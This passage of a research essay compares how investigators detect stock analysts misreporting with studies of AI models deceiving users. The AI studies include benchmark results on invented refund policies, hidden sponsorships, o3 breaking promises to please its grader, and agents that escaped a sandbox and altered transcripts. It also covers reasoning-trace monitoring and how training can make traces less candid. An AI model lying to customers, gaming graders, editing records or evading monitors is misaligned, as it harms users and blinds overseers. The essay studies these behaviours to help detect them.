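The measure has two parts. Ratings run from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"). Rating optimism is the analyst's rating minus the consensus, which is the average of at least three analysts' ratings. Forecast optimism is the analyst's earnings forecast minus the consensus forecast, divided by the previous day's share price and multiplied by 100. Then

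two-tongues measure = rating optimism − forecast optimism.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar count any result above zero as strategic distortion. Suppose a stock trades at $40, the consensus rating is 4 and the consensus forecast is $2.00 a share. Four imaginary analysts publish the following:

| Analyst | Rating | Forecast | Rating optimism | Forecast optimism | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $1.80 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
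| B | 5 | $2.40 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | $2.20 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 3 | $1.40 | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The measure is designed to catch analysts like A, who recommends the stock more strongly than colleagues elsewhere while expecting lower earnings. B is enthusiastic in both the recommendation and the earnings forecast, and scores zero. But the measure also counts C and D as distorters, even though C is optimistic in both and D is pessimistic in both. Whether it catches them depends on how many rating points one treats as equal to a given difference in earnings, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

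The study's best evidence, which does not depend on that exchange rate, comes from analysts whose banks had underwritten shares for some of the companies they covered but not for others. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether these analysts' higher ratings went with higher forecasts. They did for companies without ties to the bank, though the link was weak enough to be due to chance. For the bank's clients, higher ratings went with lower forecasts. Chance alone would produce a difference that strong about 4% of the time.

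This result is hard to explain by sincere admiration. If a bank had won a client because its analyst really believed in the company, the analyst should have expected good earnings too. The analyst might have expected a bad year followed by a bright future, but affiliated analysts in this sample were also less optimistic than others about long-term growth. (In their earlier sample, Lin and McNichols found affiliated analysts slightly more optimistic about it, forecasting growth of 21.3% a year against 20.7%.)

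Affiliated analysts also kept a "strong buy" rating 40 days longer than unaffiliated analysts did, but revised their forecasts at almost the same speed. An analyst who had trouble accepting bad news about a client would presumably be slow to change both the rating and the forecast.

### How many of the flagged analysts were misreporting?

Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that more than half of analysts distort strategically. They base this on the 56% of same-day pairs of ratings and forecasts that scored above zero. But about half of honest analysts' pairs would also score above zero if their ratings and forecasts varied independently around the consensus. The median score was only 0.02.

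A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that honest pairs score above zero half the time and misreports always do. If a share x of all pairs are misreports, then

x + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.56,

which gives x = 0.12. On these assumptions 12% of pairs are misreports, and they make up only about a fifth of the pairs that the measure flags. The true share could be higher, since the measure will miss an analyst who inflates the rating and the forecast together. It could also be lower, if honest analysts score above zero more than half the time.

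An honest analyst might well pair a favorable rating with a low earnings forecast, because a rating depends on the share price and an earnings forecast does not. An analyst can expect a disappointing year and still think the stock is cheap. It may also be unclear which of the two statements is false. If managers have persuaded an analyst to publish a forecast that the company can easily beat, the misreport may be the forecast rather than the rating.

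Another check is whether an analyst's scores show a repeated pattern, since random noise should not. An analyst whose last same-day pair for a stock scored above zero had a 62% chance of scoring above zero on the next pair for that stock, compared with 49% if the last pair did not. The score therefore reflects something lasting, but not necessarily dishonesty, because an analyst who consistently believes that a company is cheap despite poor earnings would also repeat the pattern.

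An analyst's score on one stock barely predicts the same analyst's score on another. Analysts who had scored above zero on one stock did so on a different stock 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. The persistence therefore comes mostly from the particular pairing of analyst and company, not from the analyst's character. Within a pairing, both the pressure to please and an honest opinion could last for years.

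When Malmendier and Shanthikumar also matched new forecasts with older ratings that were still in force, the gap in repetition widened to 75% versus 34%. They attribute the wider gap to analysts who delayed downgrades, but some of the widening may be automatic because one old "buy" can be counted several times for the same analyst.

The measure is more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for deciding who is guilty, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar describe it as a way to identify candidates. On the figures above, a regulator who punished every analyst with a positive score would mostly punish honest ones. But reading the emails of analysts with large, repeated scores would probably uncover more misreporting than reading those of analysts picked at random.

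### Saying "buy" while favoured funds sell

The third approach compares what an analyst tells the public with what favoured clients do. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) studied analysts in China, who publish very little bad news. Of 123,097 recommendations between 2010 and 2016, 95% were "buy" or "strong buy", and only about one in a thousand was "sell" or "strong sell".

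Outsiders can't hear what these analysts tell fund managers in private, so Hirshleifer and colleagues measured the share of a fund's sales in an industry that came from stocks a given analyst was publicly recommending. Suppose an analyst recommends stocks A and B, and in the same half-year a fund sells equal amounts of B, C and D. The measure is one third, because only the sale of B went against the analyst's public advice. They excluded any stock that the analyst later downgraded in the same period.

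A fund manager may sell a recommended stock simply because they disagree with the analyst. To distinguish disagreement from a private warning, Hirshleifer and colleagues used the votes in an annual Chinese competition for the best analysts. Fund managers vote secretly for up to five teams of analysts in each industry, and winning can bring an analyst a bigger bonus or a promotion. A manager who thought the analyst's "buy" was wrong should be less inclined to vote for that analyst, while a manager whom the analyst had privately warned should be more inclined to.

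The managers were more likely to make an analyst their first choice if the analyst scored higher on the measure. Moving from the 25th percentile to the 75th raised the chance by 10% of its average, a modest effect equivalent to a rise from 5% to 5.5%. The effect was stronger where the fund already did business with the analyst's brokerage, and where outsiders had little information about the companies.

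It was also stronger in industries where the manager had little skill at picking stocks. This helps rule out the possibility that managers saw through the public ratings on their own, since they should have done that best in the industries they knew well.

Share prices are consistent with the same explanation. Among stocks that analysts publicly recommended, those bought by the managers who voted for the analysts did better than those the managers sold, by 2.5 percentage points between the second and fortieth trading days after the recommendation. They gained a further 3.2 points over the next 180 days. The stocks the managers sold still rose by about 1% when the recommendation came out, evidently because some investors were buying on the public advice, but lost most of that gain within 40 days.

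The evidence for private communication is good but indirect. Funds disclosed their full holdings only twice a year, so a fund might have sold months before the analyst said "buy", or months afterwards, when the price had already risen. The study also cannot show what an analyst told a manager.

Even where an analyst did pass on a private view, the public rating may have been sincere. An analyst might think both A and B are worth buying, but tell a favoured manager that A is better. A manager with limited money could then sell B to buy more of A. Hirshleifer and colleagues describe a strategy in which the analyst gives the same favourable rating to very good stocks and to less good ones, and tells only the fund which stocks are the very good ones. The shared rating resembles the word "high" in Crawford and Sobel's model, which is true of every value in a wide range. The public "buy" is informed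 misreporting only if the analyst thinks the stock is not worth buying. Researchers cannot tell from the funds' trades how often analysts thought that.

The motive also differs from the one at Merrill Lynch. These analysts have a reason to keep their public advice vague even if their employers do no investment banking, because a private opinion is worth less to a fund once everyone knows it. The practice also occurred outside China, as some of the US settlement cases involved private warnings to institutions.

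### Private messages

A private message can show what an analyst believed about a particular stock on a particular day, without anyone having to infer the belief from averages. For example, a Merrill analyst privately called a stock a "piece of junk" while the bank gave it the top rating. An analyst who sincerely admired the stock would not have written that, though such a message can sometimes reflect exaggeration or a change of mind.

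Messages are better evidence about individuals than about the profession. Regulators did not choose their cases at random, so the emails they quoted are weak evidence of how many analysts misreported. An analyst who never wrote down their doubts would also have escaped notice.

The Merrill emails were candid partly because their writers did not expect regulators to read them. After the 2003 settlement, every analyst knew that regulators might. Analysts could share frank opinions by talking instead, and some probably did so already. In a 1997 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, McNichols speculated that analysts might warn fund managers of bad news by phone. Hirshleifer and colleagues quote a 2003 Euromoney article, according to which retail investors did not realise "you had to call analysts to get their private views". These remarks suggest that analysts gave frank opinions by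 phone before the settlement, but they do not show that analysts did so more often afterwards. Direct evidence of such a shift is scarce, partly because unrecorded conversations leave nothing to study.

There is much better evidence that staff at securities firms in general use channels their employers do not record. US rules require brokerages to keep their business communications. In December 2021 the SEC announced a $125 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities for failing to keep business messages that employees, including senior supervisors, had sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. In September 2022 it announced penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion against 16 other firms for similar failures, including Merrill Lynch, UBS and Citigroup's securities business, which had all been part of the 2003 settlement.

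The penalties in these cases show that a firm's archive can lack much of what its staff write to each other, even when the law requires the firm to keep it. But the cases concerned record-keeping, and the SEC did not accuse the firms' analysts of publishing ratings they disbelieved. The employees whose phones the firms searched in the 2022 cases included bankers and traders. People also have innocent reasons to text, such as convenience or a client's preference.

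The gaps matter most when investigators search an archive and find nothing. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of analysts are misreporting, that 60% of those leave a candid message in the archive, and that honest analysts never do. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the analyst is misreporting falls from 20% to 9%. Now suppose that analysts have learned to be careful, and only 5% of those who misreport leave such a message. Finding a message would be as incriminating as before, but finding nothing would lower the chance of misreporting only from 20% to 19%.

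Reassuring messages are also weaker evidence of honesty once analysts expect investigators to read them. An analyst who writes "I really do like this stock" to a colleague may mean for investigators to find it.

Analysts could also try to defeat the two-tongues measure by raising their earnings forecasts to match their ratings. That would be riskier than keeping quiet in an email, because the company's actual earnings would soon show that the forecast was too high, and the institutions that rely on forecasts would notice.

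## Do AI assistants misreport what they know when a goal rewards it?

Researchers can ask an AI model a question when nothing is at stake, then put the same facts into a situation where a false answer would serve a goal, and compare the answers. They can also repeat the situation many times and change only the goal. Nobody could test Wall Street analysts this way. In a test published in August 2026, some models almost never made false claims under pressure to meet a goal, while others did so in about half of their conversations.

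### Early experiments

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, act as a stock trader. Under pressure it traded on inside information and then hid the basis of the trade. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) cite the experiment as evidence that models may keep hiding such a trade when someone else asks about it. The experiment showed that a model could behave this way, but a single scenario is little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

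Taylor and Bergen used games to test whether models misreport more when a false message could help them score. The model chose A or B, then sent a message to another player, who chose last. Suppose the model scores if both players choose the same letter, and the other player scores if they differ. A model that has chosen A can gain by writing that it chose B, because a player who believes the message will choose A. They compared this game with versions in which a false message could not help, because no points were at stake or the other player had already chosen.

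All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. This resembles the comparison Shkolnikov proposed between false statements that benefit the speaker and those that don't. But most of the models were already old in 2025, and people expect bluffing in a competitive game more than from a company's help desk.

The MASK benchmark, also from 2025, covered more realistic situations. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 scenarios that gave a model some reason to state a falsehood, and compared what 30 models said with their answers when asked neutrally. Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answers in 63% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest.

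In some of these scenarios, however, the user wanted the falsehood. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request helps its user deceive other people, while an assistant that falsely tells a customer there is no refund deceives the user.

### A customer-service test with a knowledge check

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tests whether assistants lie at the user's expense. Its 112 cases, 14 in each of eight areas, cover retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 cases, a law or a retailer's published policy entitles the customer to what they want. In the other 48 it does not, so an honest assistant should say no.

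Suppose a customer returns an item and wants a refund to their card, which the policy allows, but the company would prefer to give store credit. Before any conversation, the researchers show the model the policy, the customer's record and the customer's message. They tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake, then ask what the customer is entitled to. They scored a model for deception only on cases where the customer was entitled to what they wanted and the model had said so in this check. Each of the 16 models with published results for the check answered correctly in 89% to 100% of the cases where the customer was entitled.

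The model then talks to the customer, played by another AI model that can look up the policy. It has up to ten turns, and must end the case by choosing one of two actions, such as refunding the card or issuing store credit. The researchers ran every case with three different sets of private instructions:

- In the control, the assistant should resolve the request accurately and follow the policy.
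- Under the business incentive, the assistant learns that the company is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds and that paying one will count against its performance record. Its objective is to avoid the refund "by any means available".
- Under the instruction to lie, the assistant must say that a card refund is unavailable and give a plausible reason. The prompt includes sample lies.

Another model, GPT-5.1, read each conversation and had to quote any false claim word for word. A program then checked that the assistant had written those words. People also labelled 60 conversations, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their labels 93% of the time, though they rejected about 9% of the lies it reported.

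The table shows the share of conversations with a false claim for ten of the 18 models when the customer initially distrusted the assistant.

| Model | Business incentive | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
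| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 | 24% | 69% |

In the control, each model with published results made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. The incentive, rather than ignorance, therefore caused nearly all of the false claims made under it.

Few of the 18 models were close to the average of 24%. Seven were below 10% and the other eleven were at 26% or more. How often a model lies when told to is also a poor guide to how often it makes false claims under an incentive. MiniMax-M2.7 and Grok 4.3 lied about equally often when told to, but under the incentive alone, Grok's rate of false claims was about eight times MiniMax's.

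The researchers call the false claims made under the incentive "emergent", because the prompt never mentions lying. But the prompt's phrase "by any means available" rules nothing out, which comes close to permission to lie. An assistant could still pursue the objective honestly, by presenting store credit attractively and hoping the customer accepts it. A milder prompt might produce fewer false claims.

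### Did the models contradict what they knew?

The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement. An assistant that admits the customer can have a refund but invents a $10 fee has made a false claim, and the check does not show that it knew there was no fee. Models made few false claims in the control, which suggests that they rarely invent such details by accident, but this is less direct evidence of what they knew.

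To narrow the measure, the researchers recalculated the rates for 15 models, counting only conversations in which the assistant never mentioned the option the customer was owed. The average rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% under the incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% under the instruction to lie. The lower figures come closer to measuring informed misreporting as defined here, though they still include some conversations where the false claim was about something else.

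Models usually misled customers by inventing a policy. In every area except debt collection, 82–96% of the lies involved an invented policy, counting lies told under both the incentive and the instruction. In one conversation, Llama 3.1 8B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to issue a refund "without giving in to their request". It then invented a rule, telling the customer that people closing their accounts could receive only store credit.

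A model may also represent the same facts differently once it has a goal. The neutral question shows only that the model could state the truth a moment earlier in a separate exchange, not what information it was using when it wrote the false sentence.

The researchers looked for that information in a small pilot with two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. On 16 short questions about eligibility, they measured how far that activity favoured "yes" over "no". At the end of the question, the signal was similar whether the prompt asked for honesty or a false denial. By the first word of the answer, it was weaker when the prompt asked for a denial. In Qwen, the signal also distinguished eligible from ineligible customers before the answer began, even when the model was about to deny eligibility.

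This fits the idea that Qwen still had the correct answer available when it gave the false one. But the researchers do not treat the signal as a measure of belief, and the pilot used direct instructions to lie rather than incentives.

### Which customers were deceived?

The simulated customers began with high, medium or low trust in the assistant. Their initial trust had almost no effect on how often models made false claims, which stayed at 24–25% on average under the incentive, but it had a large effect on whether those claims succeeded. Outside debt collection, a false claim succeeded if the customer failed to detect it and did not get what they were owed. Among the eleven models that often misled customers under the incentive, 18% of false claims succeeded against distrustful customers and 58% against trusting ones. Customers detected 72% of false claims when they began distrustful and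 32% when they began trusting.

The pattern resembles the one among investors, where individuals took "buy" ratings at face value and large traders discounted them. But the researchers partly built it into the test by prompting trusting customers to accept any plausible explanation and distrustful ones to check the policy. The figures therefore show what happens if people behave that way, and real customers may be easier or harder to fool.

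The test was also limited to English and to disputes with a yes-or-no answer. Each model faced just eight relevant cases per area at each level of trust. When the researchers repeated the incentive test on three models, a model's rate in a given area changed by an average of nine percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though chance cannot explain the gap between 0% and 53%.

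GPT-5.5 made no false claims in about 190 scored conversations under the incentive. If these were independent, its true rate could still be as high as 1.6%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, it would mislead 16,000 of every million customers in this position. The table describes the systems of mid-2026, and developers have released stronger models since the test.

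### Recommending the sponsor's product

A company can also profit from an assistant that never says anything false. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission, but did not require it. Of the two flights available to the user, the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

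Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that was not a sponsor, and models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stops. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Some also praised the sponsored flight more than the facts justified. Claude 4.5 Opus never did that, but it almost always concealed the sponsorship.

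Little of this clearly counts as informed misreporting. Leaving out a sponsorship is an omission, and selecting true facts to favour one flight is paltering. The recommendation itself is harder to classify. A model that says the more expensive flight is better for the user, but would say the opposite without a sponsor, is behaving much like an analyst who rates a bad stock "buy". Wu and colleagues did not check what each model would have recommended without the sponsorship, so their results can't show whether any model did this.

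Wall Street analysts also combined accurate facts with slanted advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts inflated their ratings of client companies but not their earnings forecasts, which investors could soon check. The models could slant their flight recommendations without stating a false fact, so their accuracy need not be a response to the risk of being checked. In KnownLieBench, meeting the goal usually did require a false statement, because a customer who hears the true policy will ask for the refund.

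A user can sometimes get around the advice if the facts are accurate. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. A short request from the user cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models. This helps only users who suspect a problem. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how chatbots' promotion affects people who have not been told about it.

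Instructions from the operator had less consistent effects. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

### Does reasoning make models more honest?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. More reasoning could help a model notice that it is about to mislead someone, or help it mislead them more effectively.

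Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that reasoning made models choose honesty more often. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose the honest or the deceptive option either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences.

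Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and somewhat less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. By contrast, people in other research became less honest when they had time to think.

The content of the reasoning does not fully explain the effect. Another model, shown the reasoning without the final decision, correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, about as well as guessing. Deceptive choices often changed to honest ones when Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its internal activity, while honest choices rarely changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning works in a similar way, by disturbing an unstable deceptive answer until the model settles on an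 honest one.

These dilemmas measure which option a model picks for a described situation, with no user to mislead and no company target to meet. Where a company's interest was involved, reasoning did not reliably help. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 17 percentage points for well-off users and lowered it by about 9 points for disadvantaged users, though the decrease could be due to chance. In Taylor and Bergen's games, models that scored higher on reasoning tests tended to misreport more, but those models also differed in many other ways.

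KnownLieBench also let every model reason briefly in private before each message, and many still made false claims. A model that reasons carefully about how to meet a target may conclude that a false statement is the easiest way.

### Pressure from training

The experiments so far put the pressure in the prompt, but training can create it too. Researchers have difficulty distinguishing a model whose goal is honesty from one whose only goal is a high score, because both will behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

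Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards answers a grader prefers. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and articles, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it.

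Each copy then took a programming test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
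| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared when the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, and in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the style tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

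Someone can make a promise sincerely and break it later, so a broken promise is not always informed misreporting. But in one example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that it would promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway, and called this "explicit deception". The falsified report is a clearer case of informed misreporting, because the model must state numbers that contradict the ones it has.

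These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the versions the public used. The evidence of change over training also comes from a single run. Training on the invented documents may have altered the models in unintended ways. At the early stage, the model broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty. These side effects are less likely to explain why the gap between the two copies widened from 16 points to 78.

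Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a grader and users as a test, and sided with the users. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.5's perfect record in KnownLieBench. The model may be honest with customers, but it might also have behaved well because it recognised the refund cases as a test.

The KnownLieBench researchers had little success when they tried to train a model directly to be dishonest. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, handle many cases under the incentive, then trained it to imitate selected conversations that ended as the company wanted. The share of conversations with a false claim barely changed, rising from 51% to 52%. Training on conversations that ended with the customer receiving what they were owed reduced the share to 40%, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

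This is weak evidence that rewarding a company's preferred outcome is harmless. The training was brief, and the original model reached that outcome in only 10% of its conversations, so there were few examples to imitate. A model could also reach the outcome without lying.

When the researchers selected training conversations in which the assistant had lied, the model made false claims no more often under the incentive, but its false claims in control conversations succeeded more often, up from 41% to 77%. Selecting honest conversations raised the success rate almost as much, to 76%. Training on these dialogues apparently made the model more convincing whichever behaviour the researchers selected for, and a company that counted only how often its assistant lied would miss the change.

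Training that has nothing to do with honesty may also make small models less honest, even if nobody rewards them for misleading people. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training data for two small open models. With 1% bad data, honesty scores on part of the MASK benchmark fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Results on another test of deception were erratic, and some models trained on more bad data scored better than those trained on less.

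### How far the comparison with analysts goes

The two cases are most alike in their basic situation. An analyst at Merrill Lynch and an assistant in KnownLieBench both had information that the listener needed, and a company stood to gain if the listener did not get it. Neither needed an order to lie. Salomon's head of investment banking told Grubman not to downgrade certain stocks, and the KnownLieBench prompt included an instruction to avoid a refund. Both speakers then had to work out what to say. Listeners who trusted them were the most at risk.

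Analysts and AI models have very different motives. An analyst who lost a major client could expect a smaller bonus or a damaged career, but a model has no salary or career. The KnownLieBench prompt warned that a refund would count against the assistant's performance record, but the record was fictional, and nothing would have happened to the model if it had paid the refund. Because the prompt combined this warning with a direct objective, the experiment cannot show whether the warning had any effect, and the models may simply have been following the objective.

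Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the reward affects models less than it would affect a well-paid analyst. When the researchers varied the commission on the sponsored flight between 1% and 20%, models did not consistently recommend the flight more often as the commission rose. Their recommendations changed more consistently with how much the user could afford. This evidence is only suggestive, because some models recommended the sponsored flight so often at every commission that their rate could not rise much.

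For a model, the gain from misreporting (G in the earlier condition) consists mostly of past rewards. An analyst misreports to earn a later bonus, whereas a model misreports because training made it more likely to follow an operator's goals or do what a grader would reward, and it may continue after the rewards stop. The late version of o3 acted on what it believed its grader wanted, even though the test gave it no reward.

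The gain also goes to a company, not to the assistant. Merrill Lynch gained from its analysts' ratings too, but it had to share the proceeds with them in salaries and bonuses. An operator whose assistant talks a customer out of a $100 refund keeps the whole $100. The developer that trained the model is often a separate company, which may lose some of its reputation but receives none of the refund money. Fining or dismissing an analyst, as regulators did with Blodget and Grubman, has no obvious equivalent for an assistant, so a penalty would have to fall on the operator or the developer, or take the form of lower scores in training.

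Operators also have less to negotiate than bankers, who had to win over analysts and were sometimes refused. An operator can change an assistant's goal by editing a sentence in its system prompt, and the change reaches every customer at once. The main obstacle is the model's training. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never made a false claim even when the prompt told them to lie, so an operator that wanted false claims would have struggled to get them from either model, but it could choose a different one.

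The evidence on analysts covers real ratings and real losses to investors, but it only occasionally shows what the analysts believed. With AI models, researchers can check what a model knows before each conversation and run the same case with and without the incentive. But KnownLieBench used simulated customers and refunds, so its rates do not measure how often companies' assistants mislead real people.

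## What could serve as the private record of an AI system?

Investigators could learn what Merrill Lynch's analysts believed from thousands of candid, dated emails. An AI assistant sends no private emails to colleagues, so judging whether it believed what it told a customer requires another kind of record. That record must show what the model knew, be possible to collect across a very large number of conversations, and stay candid once developers and operators start checking it.

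### Asking a neutral question

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it when nothing is at stake, as researchers did before every KnownLieBench conversation in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. Anyone with access to the model can do this, and it requires one short extra answer per case, so a company could check thousands of disputes a day.

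A model's answer to a neutral question shows what it can state, which may differ from what it relied on. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that a cancelled flight entitles them only to a voucher. When someone shows the same model the airline's policy and asks a neutral question, it answers that the traveller can have cash. The assistant may have misreported what it knew, or it may have guessed without opening the policy. A log of the conversation can help distinguish these explanations. In KnownLieBench, the assistant uses one tool to read the customer's record and another to read the policy, so an investigator could see whether it had read each one.

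A model could also know the policy and still fail the neutral question. If training has taught it to favour the company in every refund dispute, it may do so even when nobody has mentioned a target. KnownLieBench would then classify the model as ignorant of the policy and leave the case out of its count of false claims. This can't have affected many cases in that test, because the models with published results answered at least 89% of the relevant questions correctly. It would matter more if regulators relied on such questions, since a developer could then train a model to give convenient answers to them.

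### Reading the reasoning trace

Reasoning traces are the closest match to the emails. A model writes them in ordinary language while working on a particular case, and a company can store them all. They can also be just as incriminating. In one trace, o3 described its plan to break a promise as "explicit deception".

Another model can read the traces from millions of conversations, which are too many for any team of people. OpenAI researchers tested this approach in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks, and look for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

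An incident in July 2026 provides some support for monitoring traces, but also shows that a monitor helps only when it is in use. AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their restrictions and broke into another company's systems while OpenAI's trace monitor was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

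Outside investigators later examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. According to Henry, they found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and they could not rule out better disguised changes. The agents believed that a scorer would read the transcripts. Companies can reduce this problem by storing traces where the model cannot edit them, much as a bank keeps its own copies of employees' emails.

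Even a protected archive contains only what the model wrote, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

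The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

A model may write pages of reasoning to solve a hard mathematical problem, but it needs very little reasoning to invent a refund rule about opened packages and can do so as it writes the sentence. A reasoning trace with no mention of deception is therefore weak evidence of honesty, like a clean email archive at a bank whose staff discuss sensitive matters by text.

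Some models can also change the content of their traces on request. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it did not yet exist. A model that can control its reasoning on request does not necessarily do so to hide something, but investigators have less reason to trust its traces.

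### Google's accidental penalty

Analysts had reason to write less candidly once regulators published their emails. Training can also make a model's written reasoning less candid, even if the model never learns that anyone reads it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, so training could penalize the model for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

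To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

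This could badly mislead someone who read only the reasoning. As a rough illustration, if the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions, it would later take 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The reader would see shortcuts fall by 10% when they had risen by 26%. A program that searched for the tell-tale terms would show an even bigger drop. But the traces were still useful at the end of training, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

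Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in that run stayed roughly constant throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training will favour reasoning that omits the shortcut if answers score better that way.

The evidence comes from a small run and concerns shortcuts on tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant that misleads customers. Still, the direction was unsurprising. OpenAI's researchers had already found in *CoT Monitoring* that a modest amount of training against a trace monitor could improve a model's behaviour, while too much taught it to hide its intentions and keep reward hacking.

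Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That practice preserves the traces as evidence, but it can be hard to follow. Suppose a developer trains five versions of an assistant, finds admissions of lying in the traces of four, and releases the fifth. No grader has penalised any reasoning, but the developer has still selected for traces without admissions. The fifth version may be the most honest of the five, or it may just write less in its reasoning. To find out, the developer would have to check what it told customers against the policy, just as Google could look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

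### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These can contain information that never appears in the model's output. Researchers read them in two main ways.

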